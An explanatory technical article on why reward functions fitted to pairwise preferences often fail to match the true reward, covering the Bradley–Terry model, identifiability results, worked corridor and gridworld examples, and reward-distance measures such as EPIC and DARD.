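# Poor reward recovery in preference-based learning: why fitted reward functions often fail to match the true reward

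## How a reward is fitted to comparisons, and what recovering it could mean

Preference-based learning is a family of methods for teaching a computer program a task through comparisons. A judge, who may be a person or another program, sees two short pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. The learner uses these choices to build a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of behaviour, and an agent then trains to collect as much of that reward as it can. The approach suits tasks that people recognise when they see them done but cannot easily put into a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Developers of language models use the same method to train chat assistants. In experiments where the researcher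 knows the true reward function beforehand, the function learned from comparisons often differs from it, sometimes badly.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the agent chooses an action, which moves the environment from its current state (for a simulated robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) to a new one, and the reward function assigns the step a number. The return is the sum of these numbers over a stretch of behaviour; many algorithms discount it, so that later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to raise the expected return. A programmer usually supplies the reward function, but in preference-based learning it is fitted to comparisons. The learner cuts short segments from the agent's trajectories (complete runs) and shows them to the judge two at a time. The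 judge answers each time with a preference label: the first is better, the second is better or, in many versions, the two are equally good.

### From labels to numbers

To get from labels to a reward function, the learner needs an assumption about how rewards give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players: the difference between two scores fixes the chance that one side wins. The score of a segment is its return, so for segments A and B with returns R(A) and R(B),

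$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The judge picks A over B 50% of the time when their returns are equal, 73% when A's return is 1 higher, and 95% when it is 3 higher.

The learned reward is normally a neural network, and its parameters start out random. Fitting adjusts them to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss

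$$L = -\sum_{(A,B)} \left[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

where μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the judge chose A, the reverse if the judge chose B, and both are one half for a tie. Suppose the current network puts A ahead by 3. If the judge did choose A, the pair adds only 0.05 to the loss. If the judge chose B, it adds 3.05, and the next update will push the two returns towards each other or past each other. A gap of 1 is a more cautious bet, costing 0.31 when right and 1.31 when wrong.

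The formula uses only the difference between the two segments' total rewards. A segment of ten steps that earn 0.4 each has the same total as one in which a single step earns 4 and the other nine earn nothing, so a single label doesn't identify which steps earned the reward. Fitting to many overlapping comparisons is intended to resolve this ambiguity. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same model and fitting procedure for language models, with a prompt and its response in place of the segment.

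### The online loop and the fixed dataset

Researchers had fitted rewards to preferences before 2017, mostly in small problems or with hand-chosen features of the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues introduced the modern form that year, with neural networks for both the policy and the reward. In their procedure, the agent acts in the environment under its current policy. From those runs, the learner selects pairs of clips one or two seconds long on which several separately trained reward networks disagree most, and sends them to the judge. It then refits the reward to all the labels collected so far, the agent trains on the new reward, and the process repeats.

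Under this arrangement, the agent's reward function changes each time new labels arrive. The labels also cover only behaviour the agent has produced, which late in training may be a narrow part of what is possible. *PEBBLE* (2021), an online method that many later papers build on, handles the changing reward by recomputing it for all the agent's past experience whenever the reward network is updated. It also begins with a period in which the agent only seeks out varied states, so that the judge's first comparisons are informative.

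In the offline version, the learner fits the reward once instead of in a loop. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual data as stored behaviour from an unknown policy and labelled pairs of segments drawn from that behaviour. Once the reward is fitted, the agent can train on the stored behaviour with any offline algorithm and no further interaction with the environment, as in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021). In an intermediate version, the labels stay fixed but the agent trains on the fitted reward in a live simulator, where it can reach states that the labelled segments don't cover.

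Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their queries at the start of training, and the results were poor. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward had captured only part of the game. They concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns. The offline version lacks this continued feedback, but it doesn't need the judge after the initial comparisons.

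### Why the judge is usually a program

When people compare the clips, a researcher can watch the trained agent and ask whether it does what those people wanted, but cannot compare the learned reward with the true one, because a person has no reward function that anyone can look up. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, therefore uses simulated teachers, as Christiano and colleagues had done in some of their experiments. It takes a task that already has a hand-written reward function, hides that function from the learner, and has a program use it to answer every query. The hidden function is the true reward, used first to generate the labels and afterwards to grade the result.

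The simplest teacher is perfect and always picks the segment with the higher true return. A noisier teacher follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in true return multiplied by a constant β. It chooses at random when β = 0 and approaches the perfect teacher as β grows. Lee and colleagues score an agent by dividing its average true return by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward. This design is still standard. For example, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) generates preferences from a ground-truth reward and fits them with the Bradley–Terry model and the cross-entropy loss.

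Hand-written benchmark rewards are simple, often little more than distances and speeds added together, so recovering one is weak evidence that a method can recover subtler human goals. Failing to recover one is more informative, because if the learned reward is wrong even when a perfect teacher has answered every comparison, mistakes in the answers can't be the cause.

### Four achievements under one name

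"Recovering the reward" can mean at least four things, and a reward function can satisfy one without satisfying the others. In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of nine cells, numbered 0 to 8 by their distance from a goal in cell 0. The agent starts in cell 4 and at each step moves one cell either way or stays still. The run ends when the agent reaches the goal, or after 100 steps. The true reward for a step is minus the number of the cell where the step ends. The best policy walks straight to the goal, for a return of −3 − 2 − 1 − 0 = −6.

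One way to recover a reward is to predict preferences. The researcher sets some labels aside, fits the reward to the rest, and measures held-out preference accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons that the learned reward orders correctly. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus 10 on every step. Any two segments of equal length gain the same amount, so the gain cancels in the formula and the learned reward predicts every choice with exactly the right probability. But because every step now earns a positive reward, walking to the goal returns 34, while standing in cell 1 until time runs out returns 897. An agent trained on this reward learns to stay beside the goal, for a true return of −103. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe the same reversal in a grid where each step has a reward of −1. Changing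 the −1 to +1 changes no preferences, but the best policy then avoids the goal.

A stricter standard is that the learned reward match the true one up to harmless changes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) count ambiguity about the reward as harmless if every candidate leads to the same result in the application at hand. For choosing a policy, doubling all the rewards is harmless, and so is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for reaching a state and subtracts it on leaving. The extra 10 per step is not harmless in the corridor, because runs there differ in length. If every run lasted exactly 100 steps, it would add 1,000 to each and alter no ranking. Knox and colleagues suspect that this weakness is partly why researchers commonly fix the length of runs. Christiano and colleagues removed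 early endings from their benchmarks for a different reason, which was that an ending reveals information about the task. *UBP2* (2026) aims only to recover some member of the class of reward functions that produce the same preferences, rather than the true reward itself.

A third standard is how an agent behaves when trained on the learned reward. In a relearning test, the researcher freezes the learned reward, trains a new agent on it from scratch, and scores that agent by the true reward. A learned reward can pass without closely matching the true one. For example, an agent trained on a reward of −1 for every step, whatever its distance from the goal, and 0 for the step onto the goal still walks straight there. Yet under this reward, the Bradley–Terry model gives even odds between three steps spent in cell 8 and three spent in cell 1, while under the true reward the two differ by 21 and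 the model is almost certain which is preferred. In the offline version of the test, even a constant reward can pass. For *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), the researchers first had to look for tasks on which a constant reward, such as zero everywhere, did not already produce good performance.

The last and most lenient standard for behaviour is the success of the agent that trained alongside the reward in the online loop. Suppose that agent learned early to walk to the goal and has not been behind its starting cell since. The final reward network gives the correct reward for every cell except cell 7, where it gives +10 because no recent label provides information about that cell. The old agent never goes there and gets the best possible return, −6. A new agent, which starts by moving at random, finds cell 7 and stays there, getting a learned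 return of 969 but a true return of −697.

| Learned reward in the corridor | Predicts preferences | Matches up to harmless changes | Good policy for a new agent | Good policy for the agent trained alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward plus 10 per step | Yes, exactly | No, since runs differ in length | No | No |
| −1 per step, 0 at the goal | Often not | No | Yes | Yes |
| Right except for +10 in cell 7 | Yes, on segments from the agent's recent runs | No | No | Yes |

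Experiments show the same separations. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted rewards offline on three simulated robot tasks. The fitted rewards ordered between 93% and 98% of unseen comparisons correctly, but agents trained on them did far worse by the true reward than agents trained on the true reward. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved more generally that a low enough expected error on test data guarantees a small policy regret (the true return lost by following a policy instead of the best one). But they also proved that for any fixed level of error, the regret can be large under some realistic data distributions.

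In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) study the gap between agents trained while the reward is being learned and new agents trained on the frozen reward. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they gave the original agent more training between rounds of queries while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Its true return rose, but the true return of new agents fell.

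How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Someone who needs one policy for one environment can keep the agent and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but they object to calling it reward learning because they see it as a way of learning a policy, with the reward function as an intermediate step. To count as reward learning, the method should produce a reward that can also train a stronger algorithm or a different kind of agent later. Even the relearning test covers only the environment in which the researcher runs it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a gridworld case in which a network closely reproduced the true reward in its training environment but gave significantly different values in a changed one, where it would have led the agent to an object that destroys the goal. That network was trained on the true reward values, which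 carry far more information than comparisons.

### Where the complaint comes from

Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, explicitly criticized preference-based methods for poor reward recovery, arguing that they need too much feedback before they reliably recover the structure of the target reward. They judged recovery by how closely the learned reward function matched the target, separately from whether it produced a policy that reached the goal. They tested this on an 8-by-8 grid with the goal in the far corner and a perfect simulated teacher that preferred runs closer to the goal. A well-recovered reward had to be negative in every cell and lower in cells further from the goal. After 40 queries, the reward learned by PEBBLE ranked the cells correctly but was positive in all of them.

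That is nearly the corridor with 10 added to every step. More labels of the same kind would not directly have corrected this, because comparisons between segments of equal length carry no information about a constant offset. Further comparisons can still help determine how the cells' rewards are ordered and spaced. When Verma and Metcalf forced the rewards to be negative, PEBBLE's reward function trained an optimal policy even though it still matched the true reward comparatively poorly.

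Two years later, the same researchers used "reward recovery" differently. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) call a reward function well-aligned when a policy learned from it is optimal under the target reward. But the "reward recovery" they report is the true return of the agent trained alongside the reward function. A method could improve that return and still produce a reward function that fails the 2022 test.

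## What comparisons can determine about a reward, even with unlimited data

The constant offset in Verma and Metcalf's gridworld may not be the only feature of a reward that comparisons can't determine, no matter how many the judge answers. If such features affect behaviour, part of the recovery problem comes from the kind of data, and a better algorithm or more queries won't remove it.

A quantity is partially identifiable when unlimited data would narrow it down to a set of candidates but no further. Skalse and colleagues work out that set for reward functions. They model a data source as a function from rewards to data. For comparisons, the data are the probabilities that the judge prefers each segment to each other segment. Unlimited data can identify the group of rewards that give these probabilities but can't distinguish between rewards in the group, so the reward a learner returns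 depends on its starting parameters and other details of the fit. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. When the reward is used to find the best policies, for example, the ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that give the same data also have the same best policies.

### Shaping, scaling and masking

Three kinds of change to a reward matter most here. Potential shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which must be zero wherever a run ends. It then changes the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ to

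$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Take three states, Start, Middle and End, with no discounting (γ = 1). The agent can go straight from Start to End for a reward of 2, or step to Middle for 0 and from there to End for 3. The detour is better, by 3 to 2. Now give Middle a potential of 5 and the other states 0. The step into Middle earns 5 instead of 0, and the step out of it earns −2 instead of 3. The detour still totals 3 and the direct route still earns 2, so the best policy stays the same even though two of the three rewards look completely different. This holds for any potential in any environment, a result from 1999.

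Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Masking lets the reward take any value on some set of steps. These can include impossible steps, which the environment never produces, such as a jump from End back to Start. They can also include unreachable steps, which are possible from some state but never occur in a run that begins from an allowed starting state.

### What noisy comparisons fix

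Suppose the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with a known noise constant β, and labels every pair of possible segments over and over. Skalse and colleagues prove that these labels determine the reward of every possible step. The proof compares a single step with an empty segment, whose return is 0. If the judge picks the step with probability p, its reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

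This is the Bradley–Terry formula solved for the reward. With β = 1, a step that the judge picks 73% of the time has a reward of 1.

The theorem allows segments of any length, while experiments normally compare segments of equal length. In the corridor example, adding 10 to every step changed no preferences because the segments were equally long. But the same change adds 10 to a one-step segment and 20 to a two-step segment, so comparing those two would reveal it. It is less clear whether people would answer such questions as the formula requires, since someone comparing a short clip with a long one might well judge their average quality instead of their totals.

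If the judge compares only whole runs, the labels determine the reward up to shaping and changes to the rewards of unreachable steps. The shaping potential must be the same in every starting state, because otherwise the returns of runs from different starts would shift by different amounts. In the three-state example, a judge of whole runs picks the detour 73% of the time under both the original and the shaped reward. Labels from a judge of single steps would distinguish the two rewards, because that judge picks the step into Middle over the direct step to End 12% of the time under the original reward and 95% under the shaped one.

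The judge does not have to label every pair of runs. Differences in return add up along a chain of comparisons, so the labeled pairs only need to form a chain between any two runs. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses this argument for labels from several experts of unknown reliability. Each expert has a trust value that multiplies the difference in return, and only the product affects the labels. A connected set of comparisons therefore fixes the differences up to a common multiple. If trust can be negative, for an expert who answers backwards, that multiple can be negative too, because reversing the signs of the reward and of every expert's trust leaves all the label probabilities unchanged. Establishing that at least one expert is answering honestly then requires information beyond the labels.

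### Why perfect labels carry less information

A perfect judge gives the same label whether the better segment's reward is higher by 1 or by 100, so the labels rank segments but give no direct information about how much their rewards differ.

Suppose a task can end in three ways, and one reward function gives them 0, 1 and 10 while another gives them 0, 9 and 10. Both put the outcomes in the same order, so a perfect judge who compares outcomes gives the same labels under either. Now suppose an agent can choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even gamble between the worst and the best, which is worth 5 on average. The gamble is better under the first reward function, where the middle outcome is worth 1, and worse under the second, where the middle outcome is worth 9. An agent trained on the wrong function loses an average of 4 points of true return each time it makes this choice,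 even though its reward function predicts every label correctly.

Noise in the judge's choices removes the ambiguity, because how often the judge makes a mistake shows how close the two outcomes are in reward. With β = 1, a judge picks the middle outcome over the worst 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time if it is 9. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons of segments are less ambiguous than noiseless ones. They stress that this depends on the precise form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

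*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the probability of a preference as an increasing function of the difference in reward. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which that function is logistic. A learner recovers reward differences by inverting the assumed function, which works only if the judge's mistakes follow it. Suppose a judge makes a mistake 10% of the time, however large the difference. Under Bradley–Terry, the labels for each pair imply a difference of about 2.2. But if A is 2.2 above B and B is 2.2 above C, A should be 4.4 above C, while the labels for A and C also imply 2.2. The fitted differences are a compromise between these figures and do not depend on the size of the true ones.

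Another remedy is to have the judge compare gambles. If the judge is indifferent between the middle outcome and a 10% chance of the best (with the worst otherwise), the middle outcome is worth 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the judge is indifferent at 90%, it is worth 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that perfect comparisons between probability distributions over whole runs determine the reward up to shaping, positive scaling and unreachable steps, none of which changes the best policy. However, the judge must compare the distributions, not single runs drawn from them. With outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10, a 40% chance of the best is worth 4 on average, yet a perfect judge who sees one run from each side prefers the certain 1 in 60% of cases. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) contains a similar example, in which a perfect judge of sampled runs on average favours the worse policy. Logistic noise in the judge's choices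 changes the probability at which this reversal begins but doesn't prevent it. With this noise, the 40% gamble wins 56% of comparisons, but a 30% chance of the best, worth 3 on average, still wins only 49%. The problem affects methods that rank policies directly by how often their runs win, but a learner that first fits a reward to the noisy labels can still get the ranking right.

How precisely a perfect judge's comparisons determine the reward depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with two actions, one earning 1 and the other 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice also earns 1 + γ after discounting, so the judge rates this as a tie with taking the second action once. Any reward that reproduces the tie must keep the same ratio between the two actions' rewards, so only its scale remains undetermined. In environments at the other extreme, the labels stay the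 same under any change to the reward that preserves the order of the steps and leaves zero rewards at zero. Tasks with many overlapping segments and finely graded rewards are probably closer to the first case, because near-ties between different sums tightly constrain the ratios.

Knox and colleagues construct cases in which perfect labels don't determine the best policy even though every action has a certain result. Suppose an agent can fail immediately, for a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour. If each detour step gives −4, the detour is better, with a total of −8. If each gives −6, the total is −12 and failing is better. A perfect judge who compares single steps gives the same labels in both cases, because a detour step always beats the failing step and the detour steps tie with each other. Comparing two-step segments would settle this example, but for any fixed segment length, the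 same problem arises with a long enough detour. Single-step comparisons also can't determine the discount factor, which only affects the weight of later steps. Knox and colleagues also prove that labels based on regret, a different model of what people judge, identify the best policies even without noise.

| What the judge compares | What stays open | Do the labels fix the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
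| Any two segments, with Bradley–Terry noise | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Segments of equal length, with the same noise | At least a constant added to every step | Not if runs differ in length |
| Whole runs, with the same noise | Shaping and unreachable steps | Yes |
| Any two segments, without noise | At least scaling and impossible steps; in some environments, every change that preserves order and zeros | Not always |
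| Gambles over whole runs, without noise | Shaping, scaling and unreachable steps | Yes |

Perfect simulated teachers, which benchmarks use as the easy case, give noiseless labels. Once a learned reward orders every pair in these labels correctly, scaling it up always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss. So no finite reward fits best, and the scale of the learned reward depends on the network and on when training stops.

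### When the environment changes

A "yes" in the table applies only to the environment in which the judge gave the labels. If a door was locked during training and is open afterwards, the labels contain no information about the room behind it, and the reward there is whatever the network extrapolates. Shaping does not cause this problem, because it preserves the best policies in every environment.

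Skalse and colleagues also prove a much stronger result about transfer, but it is easy to misapply to comparisons. It concerns data derived from a Q-function (the expected return after taking a given action in a given state), such as an expert's demonstrations. Suppose a robot's steps on a wet floor leave it upright half the time and fallen half the time. Rewards of 10 for upright and 0 for fallen average 5, as do rewards of 5 for each. The demonstrator's choices depend only on the average, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish these rewards. On a dry floor, where the robot always stays upright, the first gives 10 and the second gives 5. More extreme splits with the same average fit the demonstrations equally well. By the theorem, the expected reward in the new environment can therefore take any value for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

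A judge who compares segments can see how each step ended. One reward gives an upright step 10 more than a fallen one, while the other gives them the same value, so noisy comparisons distinguish the two rewards, and the theorem doesn't apply to comparisons as it stands. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) develops the framework further, but for learners that infer a reward from an agent's policy, so its results don't apply directly to comparisons either.

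### A free constant for every prompt

In language-model training, the judge usually compares two responses to the same prompt. No comparison links responses to different prompts, so the data leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, even when training penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. The model doesn't choose its prompt, so a bonus that depends only on the prompt can't affect what it writes. But raw scores can't be compared across prompts, and Liu and colleagues advise either fixing the constants by some convention or relying only on relative scores. With a drift penalty, scaling the reward does matter, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

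*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) identifies a more harmful gap in the same data, which show which response won but not by how much. It proves that no algorithm given only this information can always select the best model from a limited set. In its example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another does better on two other prompts by 0.2 each. The second model wins two prompts out of three but is far worse overall. This trade-off would not arise if training could perfect the answer to each prompt separately, but in practice an update that improves some answers makes others worse. In a training run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, 27% of the validation prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with.

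The lottery problem also arises with prompts in place of chance outcomes, and in principle Bradley–Terry noise would solve it here too. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that it does. Judges will almost always reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the frequencies don't show which is worse. Most datasets also contain only one label per pair, which gives no frequency unless the model pools similar pairs. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay for each of about 25,000 improvements. Training on those amounts cut the squared error in predicting unseen amounts by 56%, compared with training on wins and losses. Some advantage was likely because the training and the test both used payment amounts. The result is therefore better evidence that the Bradley–Terry scale differs from the money scale than that the money scale is the true one.

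### More realistic judges, more ambiguity

A more flexible model of the judge can be more realistic but can also make the reward harder to identify. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which each response has both an average reward and a variance, which represents disagreement between people. Adding a constant to every average, or multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. To fix the constant and the scale, the paper adds two coarse labels per response, for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1 and a response exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, the normal distribution assumed by the model implies an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. In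 the paper's experiments, these labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the zero point and scale of the learned reward depended on those sources.

When people have different rewards, pooling their comparisons can hide which response has the higher average reward. Suppose that in one population, everyone's reward for response A is 0.29 higher than for B. In another, 60% of people prefer A by 3 and 40% prefer B by 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both populations pick A 57% of the time, but in the second, B's average reward is 2.2 higher. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with two or more types of user, the ranking by average reward can't be determined from labels without information about who gave them.

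Even a single judge may have several goals. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let the judge call two runs incomparable, for instance when one is faster and the other safer. They fit a separate reward for each goal, built from known features of the behaviour. With two goals, sufficiently varied comparisons leave open which reward belongs to which goal and how large the conflict between the goals is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards fit equally well. Either way, the comparisons determine the sum of the rewards, which is enough for an agent that only needs to maximise that sum.

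### How much of the shortfall this explains

Ambiguity easily explains why a learned reward's values differ from those of the true reward. It is a much weaker explanation for why an agent trained on the learned reward behaves badly, because most of the ambiguity does not change the best policy when the environment stays the same.

Suppose an agent trained from scratch on a learned reward optimises it well but gets a poor true return. If all runs have the same length and actions have deterministic results, the learned reward ranks the agent's run at least as high as a better policy's run from the same starting state, while the true reward ranks it lower. A perfect judge who compared the two whole runs would expose the mistake with one label. Labels could therefore have ruled out this reward, and the failure comes from comparisons that the learner never requested or did not fit. The same is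 true of the corridor reward that was wrong only in cell 7. The ambiguity in these theorems exists only among rewards that reproduce every preference. Tien and colleagues' rewards misordered some unseen comparisons, so labels could have ruled them out too.

The argument fails when its assumptions don't hold. In random environments, even perfect labels can fail to determine whether a gamble is better than a safe option, although this should matter less for the usual simulated robots, whose physics is largely deterministic. Short segments can hide a trade-off that plays out over a longer stretch. Where runs differ in length, the free constant can cause serious errors. Knox and colleagues found that the standard model performed catastrophically in gridworlds of this kind, with both simulated and human preferences, unless they corrected for the constant. The constant also caused the failure in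 Verma and Metcalf's grid.

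## Measuring how far a learned reward is from the true one

A researcher who knows both the true and learned rewards still has to choose how to compare them. Averaging their squared difference over steps works badly. Doubling a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies, but it can make this difference arbitrarily large. Two opposite rewards with values near zero differ very little but rank policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives both cases as reasons to look for a better measure. The measures researchers use instead each treat some differences as harmless, and most depend on which steps or runs the researcher uses.

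Suppose a delivery robot picks one of ten routes every hour and always returns to its dock before choosing again. Routes 1 to 9 have true rewards of 1 to 9. Route 10 crosses a flooded yard and has a true reward of 0. The robot has never taken it, so no labelled segment contains it. The learned reward matches the true reward on routes 1 to 9 but is 20 on route 10. The policy that maximizes the learned reward therefore takes route 10 every hour and earns a true reward of 0 each time, the lowest possible, when it could have earned 9.

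### Held-out preference accuracy

In symbols, with G for the true return of a segment and Ĝ for the learned return,

$$\text{accuracy} = P\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat G(A) - \hat G(B)) = \operatorname{sign}(G(A) - G(B))\big]$$

The robot's learned reward has 100% accuracy on segments made up of routes 1 to 9. If the test instead compared all ten routes with one another, one hour at a time, the learned reward would get 9 of the 45 pairs wrong, all of them pairs containing route 10, and its accuracy would fall to 80%. That would still seem high, even though the best policy under the learned reward is the worst one available. A low score can also mislead. A reward that puts route 9 first and the other nine routes in reverse order gets only 20% of the pairs right, but its best policy is the correct one.

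Accuracy ignores how large the differences in return are. When researchers measure it against a judge's noisy labels instead of true returns, it also depends on how noisy the judge is. If every test pair differs by 1 in true return and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula, even the true reward agrees with only 73% of the labels. If the judge made no errors, the same score would mean that the learned reward orders 27% of the pairs wrongly.

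### Step-by-step correlation

Another method takes a sample of steps, computes both rewards for each, and measures the Pearson correlation ρ between the two lists. The sample comes from the coverage distribution, which specifies the steps to compare and their weights. The correlation converts to a distance,

$$D_\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for rewards that rise and fall in exact proportion, 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant makes no difference.

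For the robot, the distance is 0 if the coverage distribution contains only the nine familiar routes. If it contains all ten with equal weight, the correlation is −0.05 and the distance is 0.72. If route 10 has 1% of the weight, the distance is 0.35, and if it has 0.1%, the distance is 0.12. The learned reward and its best policy are the same in every case.

Correlation is also sensitive to potential shaping. In the earlier Start, Middle and End task, shaping changed the rewards for the three steps from 2, 0 and 3 to 2, 5 and −2. The two lists have a correlation of −0.96, although the change is harmless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The plain correlation distance from the true reward was 0.369 for a shaped copy of the true reward and 0.370 for a reward fitted to preferences.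 Yet agents trained on the shaped copy averaged a true return of 78, while those trained on the fitted reward averaged 33.

### EPIC: removing the shaping first

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore shaping. It first converts each reward to a standard form, a step known as canonicalisation:

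$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently at random. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state and subtracts the average reward for leaving the old one. The last term removes any constant. EPIC is the Pearson distance between the two standard forms over the coverage distribution.

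In the three-state task, shaping raises the reward for stepping from Start to Middle by 5. If the three states are equally likely as next states, it also lowers the average reward for leaving Middle by 3.33 and raises the average for leaving Start by 1.67. Adding the Middle average to the step's reward and subtracting the Start average therefore cancels the 5 that shaping added.

Because the delivery robot has only one state, canonicalisation only subtracts a constant, so EPIC gives the same figures as plain correlation: 0 without route 10 and 0.72 with all ten routes weighted equally.

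Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits policy regret. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for rewards R_A and R_B, the return lost under R_A by following π_B is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards. K is a number large enough that K times the coverage distribution's weight on any step is at least the probability that either policy takes that step at any given time. If the coverage distribution leaves out route 10, no such number exists, because the learned reward's best policy takes that route every time. With equal coverage K is 10, but the bound is then more than 60 times the return actually lost.

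Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a point moves around a wall to a goal. They used steps from a randomly moving agent to compare four learned rewards with the true one, and then trained new agents on each.

| Reward | EPIC distance | True return of new agents |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.04 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 |
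| Inferred from demonstrations, by state | 0.57 | −27.3 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, by state and action | 0.78 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage", built to fool the measure | 0.02 | −30.4 |

The distances also separated good rewards from bad ones in a second maze with the wall in a different place. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the four learned rewards form two widely separated pairs, so the test did not require fine distinctions.

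The Mirage reward shows the same problem as the robot's route 10 in a more realistic setting. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. A randomly moving agent rarely gets there, so Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than either of the good learned rewards. When the researchers mixed in steps from an expert that often went around the wall, Mirage's distance from the true reward rose to 0.40. They recommend covering a broad range of the steps that could plausibly occur. They knew where the error was because they had put it there, but nobody knows this for a reward fitted to real data. Tien and colleagues later found that EPIC's ranking of their own rewards reversed when they moved away from the training data.

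Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the EPIC distance unchanged, because EPIC's theory assumes that runs never end. In the corridor example, the reward with 10 added to every step would have an EPIC distance of 0 from the true reward over the steps the agent can take, even though the policy that maximizes it is bad.

### DARD: keeping to steps that can happen

EPIC's canonicalisation samples the two states of a step independently, so it evaluates the reward on steps that cannot happen, such as a robot arm jumping from one position to another. A hand-written reward gives sensible values for these steps, but a neural network trained only on real movements may return arbitrary ones.

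The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) of Wulfe and colleagues uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic next states. Its standard form is

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

where S′ is a state that the model predicts after s, and S″ is one that it predicts after s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC. In one check, the researchers took a shaped copy of the true reward and replaced its values on impossible steps with random noise. This change can't affect any agent, and DARD gave a distance of 0. EPIC gave 0.53 on Reacher.

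EPIC and DARD also ranked learned rewards differently. On Reacher, EPIC put a reward fitted to preferences slightly closer to the true one (0.165) than a reward fitted to numerical values (0.182), but agents trained on the preference-based reward got a return of 33, compared with 82 for the other. DARD ranked the two correctly, at 0.064 and 0.050, though the gap is small given the large difference in return. Return is also an imperfect measure of reward quality. In the paper's other environment, where the agent dodges bouncing balls, agents trained on the true reward did worst, probably because the shaped rewards were easier to learn from.

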